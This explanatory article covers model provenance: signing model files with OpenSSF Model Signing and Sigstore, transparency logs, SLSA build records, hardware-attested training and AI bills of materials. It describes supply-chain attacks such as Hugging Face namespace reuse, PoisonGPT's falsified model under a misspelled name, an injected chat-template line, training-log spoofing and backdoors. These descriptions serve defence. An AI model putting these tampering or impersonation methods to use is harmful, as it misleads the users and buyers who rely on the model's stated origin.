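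Finally, a genuine, accurate document can accompany the wrong object. A dealer could refill a bag of certified bolts with other bolts and keep the original certificate. A volunteer does the same with a model by advertising the fine-tune's exam score beside a quantized copy that nobody has tested.

This mistake is easy to make when models are identified by name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by the security research team Unit 42, describes how someone can register an account name that a publisher on Hugging Face has abandoned and put a different model at the old address. Any program that fetches the model by name then receives the new one, and a buyer who approved the old model based on its documentation may not notice. Unit 42 found the weakness in Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms and in thousands of open-source projects.

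### Where the aviation analogy holds and fails

The six methods of faking claims about parts carry over well to models, but the difficulty of detecting them differs. Model documentation has one large advantage, the hash, which ties a claim to a file more tightly than any form ties a claim to a bolt. Buyers who check the hash can rule out the wrong file, and those who also check the signature against the right key can rule out an altered copy.

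A bad model spreads much faster than a bad part, however. AOG had to obtain every part it sold, and took four and a half years to sell about 60,000. The copycat page showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated that figure, but even the real downloads cost the attacker nothing to supply. Recalls are easier for digital files in one respect, because every exact copy of a bad file has the same hash. Users can search their disks for that hash, whereas airlines had to take engines apart to find AOG's washers. The search will miss any fine-tuned or quantized copy, because its hash is different.

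Nobody can read a model's history from its weights, and this is the hardest difference between models and aircraft parts to overcome. Metal's history is partly hidden too, as Spirit found with its titanium. But a titanium buyer mainly wants strength, which a machine can measure, while a buyer who needs to know that a model was never trained on private letters has to know its history.

Even a detailed training log may not prove which data a model was trained on. In proof of learning, the trainer saves checkpoints and the batches of data used between them, and a checker repeats some of the steps. The repeated steps never match exactly, so the checker must allow small differences. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes how a dishonest trainer could exploit this tolerance. The trainer keeps the real checkpoints but replaces the logged batches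 with batches from another dataset, chosen because they would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The log then supports a false claim that the model was trained on those substituted batches.

Researchers disagree about how well such tricks work in practice. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reported that their checks caught all the attacks then known against proof of learning. *SciCheck* (2026), a more recent proposal for verifying training, says proof of learning still has a weakness, because a cheat can fabricate a passing log with less computation than honest training requires.

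Weights contain some evidence of ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared fine-tunes from four model families with the models they came from. Someone can try to hide a fine-tune's origin by shuffling the order of its internal units, which leaves its answers the same. This shuffling destroyed more than 93 percent of the signal in a simple comparison of the weights, but barely changed the paper's proposed score. A test like this could support the claim that the tax model started from the laboratory's checkpoint, but it requires access to that checkpoint and cannot show which texts either model learned from.

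Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar weights. Writer, an AI company, has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. *Forty Questions* (2026) found that Palmyra X5 and a version of Qwen3 were each other's closest match on 96 questions with one-word answers. The paper notes that this does not prove that one came from the other.

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows how easily people can misread such evidence. The head of another AI company alleged that Upstage, a Korean developer, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, because one small group of weights was 96.8 percent similar in places. This was a serious charge because Upstage was competing in a government program that required models trained from scratch. Upstage replied that these weights look alike in almost any language model. It ended the dispute by disclosing its entire training record at a public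 session the next day, and its accuser apologized the day after, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The quoted apology was for going public so suddenly and did not include an admission that the allegation was wrong.

Model makers also have no general counterpart to the FAA or EASA, which decide who may make parts and sign for them. The web has a partial substitute in certificate authorities, which vouch for websites and which browser makers can stop accepting if they issue bad certificates. For signed files in general, Sigsum notes that there is no official body and that a publisher that makes a false claim loses only its reputation. The Korean program could set a condition and judge the entrants, but only for the few teams competing in it.

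### Choosing the checks

A buyer can easily check a hash and a signature every time. The buyer should get the publisher's key or account name from a source other than the page that offers the model, and should fetch the model by its hash, since a name can pass to a new owner. These checks detect altered copies, impersonated issuers and wrong objects. They don't detect lies that an issuer tells or repeats, and they can fail if someone has hijacked the issuing process.

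Claims about training need a witness other than the issuer, and it is usually too late to find one after training ends. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose recording each step as it happens, with a short fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and repeating a random sample of steps. With this method, training a model with about 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long. If the training data is open, a checker can confirm what went into the model. If the developer releases only the weights and the test questions, a checker can still confirm that the questions were not in the training data. This assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. A buyer who wants such a record has to ask for it before training starts, ideally in the contract.

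A seller who knows the test questions in advance can also fake a result by preparing a model or training data to suit them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine published schemes for cryptographically proving properties of a model. Most either did not state when the seller learns the test data or assumed that the seller's model or data was honest. The remedy is to choose the questions only after the seller has committed to a hash of the model and its data, though the result still holds only for the questions asked.

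To catch a supplier's lie, the buyer has to check with the source the supplier names. A call to Baoji would have exposed the forged titanium certificates. Likewise, the accountant should check the laboratory's own papers for the checkpoint rather than rely on the software company's summary of them.

Some checks can wait until after the model is in use. Trillian distinguishes "trust but verify", in which a buyer acts first and somebody checks later, from "verify before use", and recommends more checking as the possible loss grows. A wrong licence may be tolerable for a month, but the program on the copycat page began stealing passwords as soon as someone ran it, so a later check would have been too late to prevent the theft. Tan and colleagues suggest quarantining a model with incomplete documentation until someone supplies the missing evidence or repackages the files in a safer format. They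 warn that a model with perfect documentation may still contain a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger.

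## Signing model files and checking the signature

A signature on a model's files is the easiest of these provenance documents to issue and check. CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers all of a model's files, whatever their format or size.

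### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose the software company releases its tax model as three files. The first holds the weights. The second is the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The third is a chat template, which puts fixed text around each user's question before the model receives it. The company's signing program hashes each file and writes the three names and hashes into a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, which the company uploads alongside the model.

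The accountant's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the three downloaded files and compares the results. Now suppose an intruder on the download site has added a line to the chat template, telling the model to recommend a particular tax adviser. The program would find something like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
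|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4be1…90c7 | 4be1…90c7 | Yes |
| Tokenizer | a07d…13f2 | a07d…13f2 | Yes |
| Chat template | 59c8…e6a4 | d312…0b7f | No |

Under CoSAI's rule every file must match, so the program rejects the model. The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but the manifest's signature would then fail. If the intruder also signed the new manifest with a different key, everything would match except the signer.

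The manifest protects only the files it lists. If the company had listed the weights alone, the altered template would have passed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files and notes that signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack. Open hubs rarely do this, because people there treat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may adjust. Extra files are also a danger. The copycat of OpenAI's Privacy Filter did its damage through an added script, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models, before running the check, to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any files.

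### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose how buyers will link the key to a name. The simplest option is a bare key pair that the publisher creates once and uses for years. The accountant needs a genuine copy of the public key, which carries no name or expiry date.

A company certificate adds both. A certificate authority, which may be the company's own or a commercial one, signs a statement that a public key belongs to the company until a given date. The buyer stores the authority's root certificate, which the program can use to check every certificate the authority has issued. Maruseac and colleagues' sample command for this method takes a root certificate but no name, so a buyer who supplied the root of a commercial authority with thousands of customers would have to check the name separately.

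CoSAI warns that attackers can sign malicious files if a long-lived key leaks, and gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates carried malicious code to its customers in 2020. The example fits poorly because the intruders had got into the company's build system and SolarWinds then signed their code itself, so a better-protected key would not have helped.

Sigstore, a set of public signing services, removes the need for a long-lived key. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) describes the process. The signing program creates a new pair of keys on the engineer's computer. The engineer logs in to an ordinary account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and the program receives a token that identifies the account. The program sends the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, along with proof that it holds the private key. The authority returns a certificate that ties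 the public key to the account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. After signing, the engineer no longer needs the private key. An automated training job can sign in the same way under its own identity.

Google (2025) argues that the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. Sigstore's popularity supports this. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its public release in 2021. These signatures were for software in general and were made years before OMS.

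### What the transparency log adds

Sigstore also enters each signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that its operator can add to but cannot quietly change. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, and people following the log would notice. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighboring hashes on the path from the entry to the final hash, about 30 for a log of a billion entries. The publisher stores this proof beside the model.

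The accountant can check the model years later, after the certificate has expired, because the dated log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The log also exposes misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. Buyers' programs reject a Sigstore signature that has no log entry, so the insider must leave an entry that the company can find.

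The log helps only if somebody checks it, however. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor it for their own identity. The accountant's check will pass until the company notices the insider's entry and warns people. A public log also shows which account signed something and when, so a company with an unannounced model may prefer a private Sigstore service or a certificate. OMS allows both.

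### Naming the signer in advance

Anyone with a Google account can put a valid Sigstore signature on any model, including a sabotaged one. A valid signature from a stranger therefore provides almost no assurance, so the buyer specifies the expected account when using the OMS command to check a Sigstore signature. IBM tells users of its Granite models to expect Granite.Preview@ibm.com. The buyer also specifies the login service that verifies the account, because a poorly run service might confirm an address for someone who doesn't own it.

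The buyer has to get the signer's name from a separate source before looking at the signature. Reading the name off the signature and deciding that it looks right would be like checking one of AOG's certificates by calling a telephone number AOG had printed on it. CoSAI therefore wants each organization to check signers against its own policy.

A check that only confirms who signed a file will accept anything the expected account has ever signed. An intruder who controls the storage could put back last year's version, with a flaw that the publisher has since fixed, or substitute a different model by the same publisher. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes signature checks for KServe, a platform that companies use to run models. Its policy specifies the model and, where possible, the version, as well as the signer. How a buyer can be sure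 that a version is still current remains an open question.

An intruder who cannot forge a signature may delete it instead. Under Kliukovkin's strict setting, the model does not start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. An intruder can therefore keep the model offline, a drawback Kliukovkin accepts. A milder setting starts the model with a warning, but Kliukovkin recommends it only for a limited period while a company introduces the checks. CoSAI claims that once a producer has signed all its models, nobody else can release a model under that producer's name, but this is true only for buyers who know that the producer signs everything and who refuse anything unsigned.

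### Lookalike and recycled names

In 2023, *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, showed how easily someone can imitate a publisher. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators could upload under the real name, but anyone could register a similar one. A signature under the misspelled name would have been valid. A program that compared the signer's name with a stored copy of the right one would have caught the missing letter, but a person glancing at the page might not have.

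Huynh and Hardouin were probably too optimistic about defending against the impersonation. They thought it would be easy because the impersonation relied on users making a spelling mistake. But the Privacy Filter copycat reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, according to HiddenLayer, so users could find it without typing a name.

Some hubs may soon sign models themselves. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, in which the hub signed each model during upload under the uploader's account and displayed a "signed" status. OpenSSF overstates the benefit when it writes that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. A model uploaded by an account named EleuterAI would also be marked "signed", and the user would still have to notice that the name is a misspelling of EleutherAI.

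Abandoned names are harder to guard against, because the name is spelled correctly. Unit 42 gives the example of a company that buys another, moves the acquired company's models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so customers' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger takes over the old address, the redirect stops and the programs fetch the stranger's model.

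The researchers tried this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, which still listed some models as verified after their publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a hidden program. When Vertex AI ran the model, the program gave them access to the environment it was running in. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for abandoned models and blocks their deployment.

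Whether a signature helps here depends on whose name it carries. A stranger who takes over a hub account cannot sign with the former owner's company certificate, or from an email address at its domain, unless the domain has also lapsed. But if the hub vouches for its own accounts, as in the Kaggle experiment, the new owner of a name might produce signatures that look like the old owner's. The hub could prevent this by never reissuing a name, or by including a permanent account number in every signature. Buyers can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of a model they have checked.

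### Stolen keys and revocation

If a thief copies a signing key that has no certificate, the publisher has to create a new key, persuade every buyer to reject the old one, and sign all its genuine releases again. The old signatures carry no trustworthy date, so buyers cannot tell whether the publisher or the thief made them. If the key has a certificate, the authority that issued it can revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that it is no longer valid. Revocation works only if the buyer's program checks for these notices, which a computer on an isolated network may be unable to do.

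With Sigstore, a thief would most naturally target the publisher's account. Once the publisher regains control of it, the thief cannot sign anything more, but the thief's earlier signatures stay valid because the certificates were valid at the time. The publisher can find these signatures in the log and publish the hashes of the signed files so that buyers can reject them. A publisher whose bare key is stolen has no way to list what the thief signed. Buyers still have to receive the warning and search their own disks for those files.

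### What hashing costs

A program has to read every byte of a file to hash it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the method. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025).

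Sentry moves the work to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and then combines the hashes in pairs, much as a transparency log does. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, with the highest figure for a hash method called SHA3. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to compute, the same GPU was at most 30 times as fast. The SHA-256 figure is more relevant because the OMS software uses either SHA-256 or another method, BLAKE2, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Signing took about 9 milliseconds once the hash was ready. Sentry works only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and the largest model in the test, GPT2-XL, is tiny by current standards.

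Most buyers can probably do without GPU hashing. Kliukovkin found that hashing 140 gigabytes during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time. Hashing the files afterwards added 53 percent, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. GPU hashing makes more sense for a company that checks its models every time it loads them. Gan and Ghodsi recommend such frequent checks because insiders can tamper with models too, and they cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's models.

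### Who signs and who checks

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models. Signature checking has lagged behind signing. In July 2026 Kliukovkin wrote that enforcement on the buyer's side was still manual and that the proposal for KServe was still under review. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that checks signatures on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their software. The add-on checks only the models an administrator selects.

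The original signature also no longer covers a model once someone fine-tunes or quantizes it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer's signature on the new file is just as valid as an honest one's.

### What a caught liar loses

CoSAI relies on loss of trust as the penalty for false claims. It also expects producers with good security to gain trust and market share.

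This should restrain a publisher with a valuable name. Roughly, lying is profitable if the gain is larger than the value of the name multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a lie would earn $1 million, the name is worth $100 million, and the chance of discovery is 20 percent. The expected loss is $20 million, which is far more than the gain. If the signer created the name this morning, it is worth nothing, so any gain makes lying profitable.

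Whoever was behind the Privacy Filter copycat seems to have treated account names as disposable. HiddenLayer found six more malicious pages under another account, "anthfu", all uploaded on April 24, 2026. They contained a nearly identical program that fetched its commands from the same address. Distrusting anthfu would not have protected a user from the Open-OSS page, which appeared among the top trending models two weeks later.

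A signer's valuable reputation is not a reliable safeguard either if the signer expects to get away with lying. Sapa falsified its certificates even though it had hundreds of customers to lose, and NASA had lost two satellites before anyone discovered the fraud.

A transparency log makes the penalty somewhat heavier, because buyers can look up everything else the liar signed. Buyers can also refuse signers without a long record, though this shuts out honest newcomers. CoSAI also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which seems backwards, because a signature on a false statement is good evidence of who made it.

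### What signatures would have stopped at AOG

Suppose Safran, GE and the other issuers had digitally signed every certificate, and AOG's customers had checked each signature against a key they already had.

| Part of the fraud | Would signatures have stopped it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of genuine certificates | Yes | Any change breaks the signature |
| Homemade certificates in the names of Safran and others | Yes | AOG did not have their private keys |
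| False memos of shipment from Safran | Only if Safran signed its memos too | Customers would otherwise expect unsigned ones |
| Invented quality staff at AOG | No | AOG could create keys for them |
| The same form used for several sales | No, if the form was genuine | An exact copy has a valid signature |
| Parts of unknown origin | No | The signature covers the form and not the part |

Zamora Yrala would have lost his main methods, but he could have adapted. The technician at TAP could have emailed him signed files, and he could have forwarded them unchanged with unserialized washers of the same type. He would have been limited to the part numbers on the forms he received. A customer who compared quantities with Safran might also have noticed that AOG was selling more than the forms covered.

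Signatures would also have achieved little if customers had kept accepting scans, since a forger could have sent a scan instead. But if TAP had required signed files, its computers could have rejected a forged Safran certificate on the first delivery in April 2022, 14 months before anyone at TAP asked Safran about the signer.

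## Recording how a model was built

The accountant can use a valid signature on the tax model to confirm which company released it, but not how the company made it. Spirit AeroSystems likewise knew the grade of its titanium but not how the mill had processed it. A record of how the model was made would list the data, the training program and the starting weights. Software developers already sign records of how they turn source code into installable packages, and several proposals for models borrow the formats of those records.

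### A signed statement in three parts

One common format comes from in-toto, an open project for recording the steps of software production. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, a type and a predicate. The subject lists files with at least one hash of each. The type is a web address that identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan. The predicate contains the claim itself. A signing program then wraps the statement in a signed envelope.

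Because the type is separate from the content, one program can check the signature on any statement and pass the content to another program that handles that kind of claim. Several parties can also make statements about the same file. For the tax model, the software company might sign the build record, an examiner might sign the test score, and a security company might sign the scan results.

Software matches a statement to a file by hash alone, and the file's name is optional. If a volunteer renames the file, the statement still matches, but it won't match a different model given the old name. A statement may list several hashes of one file, made by different methods, and under the specification a match on any one of them is enough. MD5, an old method, is weak enough that a forger can prepare two files with the same hash, obtain a statement for the harmless one and attach it to the other.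 The specification leaves issuers and buyers to agree on acceptable methods, so the accountant's program should ignore MD5 and require something like SHA-256.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact. The envelope also does not stop anyone from deleting a statement, so a company could quietly drop one that reports a failed scan.

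### The SLSA levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an OpenSSF project that grades build records by how hard they are to fake. Level 1, as defined in SLSA's *Build*, requires only that a record exist. The record doesn't have to be signed and is trivial to forge, but it still helps catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the source code.

At Level 2 the build runs on a hosted service, which generates and signs the record itself, so a developer can no longer just type in a false source. SLSA says that an attack on this level "may be easy to perform", but that Level 2 should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

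Level 3 requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another, even within the same project, and to keep build steps from reaching the secrets used to sign the record. A typical build runs a lot of code that strangers wrote, and if any of it can reach the signing identity, it can obtain a valid record for a package of its own.

Sapa's certificates were roughly at Level 1, because its own staff wrote down the results. If the testing machine had signed each result and sent it straight to the customer, the certificates would have been closer to Level 2, and nobody could have changed a failing number into a passing one afterwards. But the staff could still have run the machine too fast or cut the samples wrongly, because they controlled the test.

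### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of free software libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). One of these packages was downloaded more than 12 million times a week, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

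The attacker had run code inside TanStack's real release process. That process reused stored files that less trusted jobs could change, and the attacker's code came in with them. The code then used the process's own temporary login to publish the packages. The attacker needed no stolen password and did not alter the release instructions. On the computers of anyone who installed the packages, the malicious code collected passwords and keys, looked for other packages that the victim maintained, and republished those with the same code inside. SLSA counts more than 170 packages in the wider outbreak, including some from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The attack reached Grafana Labs, a software company, the same day. Outside investigators brought in by the company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

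All the malicious TanStack packages carried valid build records that correctly named the service, source repository and release process. The engine releases at TAP had failed in much the same way, because AOG's washers were already inside the engines.

StepSecurity, another security company, said that the packages had valid records at SLSA Level 3, and Infosecurity Magazine repeated this. The SLSA project says that the records were valid but that npm, the registry that distributes the packages, reaches only Level 2 with its built-in build records. The project has an interest in defending Level 3, but its published requirements support its account. The attack depended on one job influencing another and on code inside a build reaching the signing identity, and Level 3 forbids both. The mistake is easy to make because signatures on Level 2 and Level 3 records look the same. A buyer who wants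 Level 3 has to find out how the build service isolates its builds, or rely on somebody who has examined it.

SLSA's account also considers what would have helped:

- A Level 3 service would have blocked the route through the stored files. It would not have corrected the unsafe setting that first let a stranger's code run with the project's permissions, which attackers also use to steal publishing passwords.
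- A rule that accepts only packages from the expected service and repository would have let these through, because both were correct. SLSA also recommends requiring evidence that someone reviewed the source code. That would probably not have helped here either, since the attacker's code entered during the build.
- Monitoring could have raised the alarm within minutes. Both release runs ended in failure because a test had noticed a problem, yet the packages had already gone out. Standard checking tools do not look at whether a run succeeded. A more careful attacker might have left no such sign.
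- Independent rebuilders, who compile the same source on their own machines, would not have used the tampered files. Where a build gives identical results each time, comparing their package with the official one would have exposed the difference.

Even Level 3 still requires trust. On GitHub, where TanStack keeps its code, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared release process instead of writing their own, so they and their users have to trust whoever controls that process.

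### What a training record would contain

A training run, like a software build, uses a program to turn inputs into files. Tan and colleagues propose using in-toto statements, signed through Sigstore, to record training runs. The table adapts their list to the tax model.

| Part of the record | Entry for the tax model | Use to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template | Confirms that the record belongs to the downloaded files |
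| Starting checkpoint | Hash of the laboratory's weights | Can be compared with the hash the laboratory signed |
| Data | Hash of the 50,000 questions, and the rule for sampling them | Lets an auditor check a dataset the company hands over |
| Code | Exact version of the training program | Lets someone read what the program did |
| Environment | Hashes of the system image and list of package versions | Shows whether a malicious package was present |
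| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seed | Needed to repeat any of the training |
| Hardware | Type of processor and driver version | Helps explain small differences when someone repeats a step |
| Run | Start and end times, hash of the log | Ties the company to one log in a dispute |

The starting checkpoint is an addition to Tan and colleagues' list of training claims, which has no separate entry for it even though a fine-tuned model gets most of its abilities from that checkpoint. The environment entry would have been useful after May 11. Under the TanStack advisory, any machine that installed an affected version that day should be treated as compromised, and a company with such records could quickly list the models it had trained on those machines.

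Tan and colleagues would record the settings and hardware only as hashes. This hides settings such as the learning rate from competitors while committing the company to specific values, which it can later reveal to an auditor. The company would need to hash a secret random number along with the settings. Otherwise, a competitor could try every plausible combination of settings until one matched.

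Each record covers one run, so a model trained in several runs needs several records. The laboratory's record should end with the same hash that the software company's record starts with. Suppose the company first trained the weights on private client letters and then recorded only a second run, on the 50,000 questions. An honest record of the second run would start with a hash that the laboratory never published, and the accountant could ask why. The company could hide the first run by entering the laboratory's hash instead. To prevent this, the service that runs the training must hash the starting file itself. This is why SLSA requires a Level 3 service to generate or verify every entry. A company that trains on its own computers and fills in its own record is much closer to Level 1.

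The code entry identifies a version of the program but may not show who wrote it, which is becoming harder to find out. Kainan and Hershman cite Google's chief executive, who said in April 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code and engineers approve it. They propose attaching another in-toto statement to each code change, listing the AI models and tools involved, their session logs, and the person responsible. They describe the design but report no results from using it.

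### Having the processor sign

A training service can still lie about what it ran, or an intruder can take it over. Hardware attestation gives part of the service's role to the processor. The processor runs a program in an area of memory that the computer's owner cannot read or change, and signs a report of what it loaded there.

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language models with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For the tax model it would work roughly as follows. Someone requests a fine-tuning run and supplies a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The Intel processor starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and hashes the virtual machine's software as it loads. The training program inside hashes the laboratory's weights and the tax questions,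 trains the model on the GPU, and hashes the result. The GPU signs a report on its configuration. Intel's attestation software on the same machine then signs all these hashes with a key that the owner of the computer cannot extract. The accountant checks the signature against Intel's and NVIDIA's public records, and compares the hashes with those of the expected software and the downloaded model.

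Large datasets complicate this because they don't fit into protected memory. Training programs usually leave them on an ordinary disk and read them in random order, so the computer's owner could change a document after the program had hashed the whole file. PAL\*M instead hashes each document as the program reads it and combines the hashes into a total that would change if a document were swapped, but not if the documents were read in a different order.

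Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations, apparently in addition to the overhead of protected mode itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from protected mode on a newer machine with eight B200 GPUs by switching only that mode on and off. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent, so a 30-day run would take three to five days longer. The GPUs calculated as fast as before, and the whole delay came from encrypting the data they sent to one another. Running a finished model was only 1 to 3 percent slower when well configured, but 30 to 40 percent slower with some common software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and tested a single machine. They did not measure the time needed to start the protected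 machine or produce the attestation.

This adds little overhead compared with the main mathematical alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model.

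### What the buyer still has to trust

Hardware attestation makes Intel and NVIDIA issuers too, so if either company designed its chips badly or lost control of its signing keys, a forger could produce convincing reports for training that never happened. PAL\*M also does not address physical attacks, such as fitting a device between the processor and its memory, or side channels, in which an attacker works out a secret key from clues such as timing. A company that wants to fake its own training record is well placed to try these attacks, because the machine may be in its own building. An accountant would have more reason to trust a report from a large cloud provider's machine, but only if the report or a separate statement shows where the machine is.

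Someone also has to read the training program and publish the hash of the version they approve. Until then, a buyer can't use the program's hash in the report to judge whether the program is trustworthy. PAL\*M assigns this job to a "trusted authority" that supplies the expected values.

The most serious gap is that the processor hashes the software when it starts but does not monitor it afterwards. In November 2026, the PAL\*M group pointed out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a machine-learning library could replace the weights after the program had hashed them, without changing the report. TanStack's build records had a similar weakness, because they correctly described the official process while somebody else's code was running inside it. The group's remedy, EVOLVE, inserts a check before nearly every instruction that writes to memory and marks the report if any code other than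 the requested operation has touched the output. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. The tests covered only small models answering requests, so the slowdown for training a language model is unknown.

Even a perfect report would establish only that a file with a certain hash went into the training. Confirming that the file really contained 50,000 licensed tax questions would require evidence of the dataset's own origin.

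### The IETF draft

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. It proposes a chain of five signed records, for the training data, the weights, the quantized copy, the deployed model and each answer the model gives. Each record after the first contains the hash of the previous one, so a client who received tax advice from the model could start from the signature on the answer and follow the chain back to the training data.

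The data record starts with a hash of each document and combines the hashes in pairs, as a transparency log does. The laboratory could then prove to a publisher that a particular article was in the training data without revealing the rest. The method does not offer a way to prove that a document was absent, which is the proof someone worried about private letters would want. The record also states that all the documents are licensed but contains no proof of this, although Sharif presents the framework as an answer to providers who make such claims without cryptographic proof.

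The draft covers the training step of this chain in the least detail. The record for the weights refers to the data record and gives an identifier for the training run, but has no entries for the code, the settings or the starting checkpoint. The introduction mentions fine-tuning, but the chain has no record for it. The software company could link its weights to its 50,000 questions but not to the laboratory's model. Sharif's hardware attestation is in the deployment record, so it describes the machine that runs the deployed model, not the one that trained it.

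Sharif wrote the draft alone, for the London company CyberSecAI, and this version expired on October 2, 2026. He acknowledges that its only signature method could not withstand a quantum computer, and leaves replacements to later versions. A separate, narrower proposal, IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), defines standard entries for a model's integrity and the origin of its training data, to go into an existing type of attestation token. Neither draft is a standard that a buyer could require a seller to meet.

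### Use in 2025 and 2026

The hardware is now fairly easy to obtain. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer GPUs with a protected mode, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support across its last three generations of chips. On machines with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, but the B200 machine that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypts them.

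The largest models are still hard to train in protected mode because of their size. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train a modern large model on one machine, let alone in protected mode. It proposes training on ordinary hardware while logging commitments to the intermediate results, then repeating selected parts of the training inside a protected processor. Protected mode may still suit some models that companies want to train, since Asad and Grunseid timed it on models with 41 and about 43 billion weights. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat. A leading laboratory's training run would need many such racks, and somebody would have to combine their reports into one. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording a model's whole history, left attestation across several machines to future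 work.

Examples of real training in protected mode are scarce. Tinfoil (2026), which sells protected computing, says that it worked with Workshop Labs to measure the speed of further training Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open model, in this mode. It does not mention giving anyone a signed record of the training. A buyer who wants a signed record for a fine-tune the size of the tax model could probably have the software company make one on rented machines.

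## Bills of materials and model cards

A buyer who cannot get a training record signed by a processor usually has to rely on the publisher's own description of the model. A bill of materials lists the model's components in a format that software can search. A model card is written for people and describes what the model is for, what went into it and how well it scored.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Manufacturers have long kept a bill of materials, a list of the parts in each product, and many software companies now keep one for the packages in each program. A bill of materials for AI adds models and datasets. The two common formats are CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) write in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that organizations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX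 for tracking security flaws. The standards body Ecma (2025) has adopted CycloneDX version 1.7.

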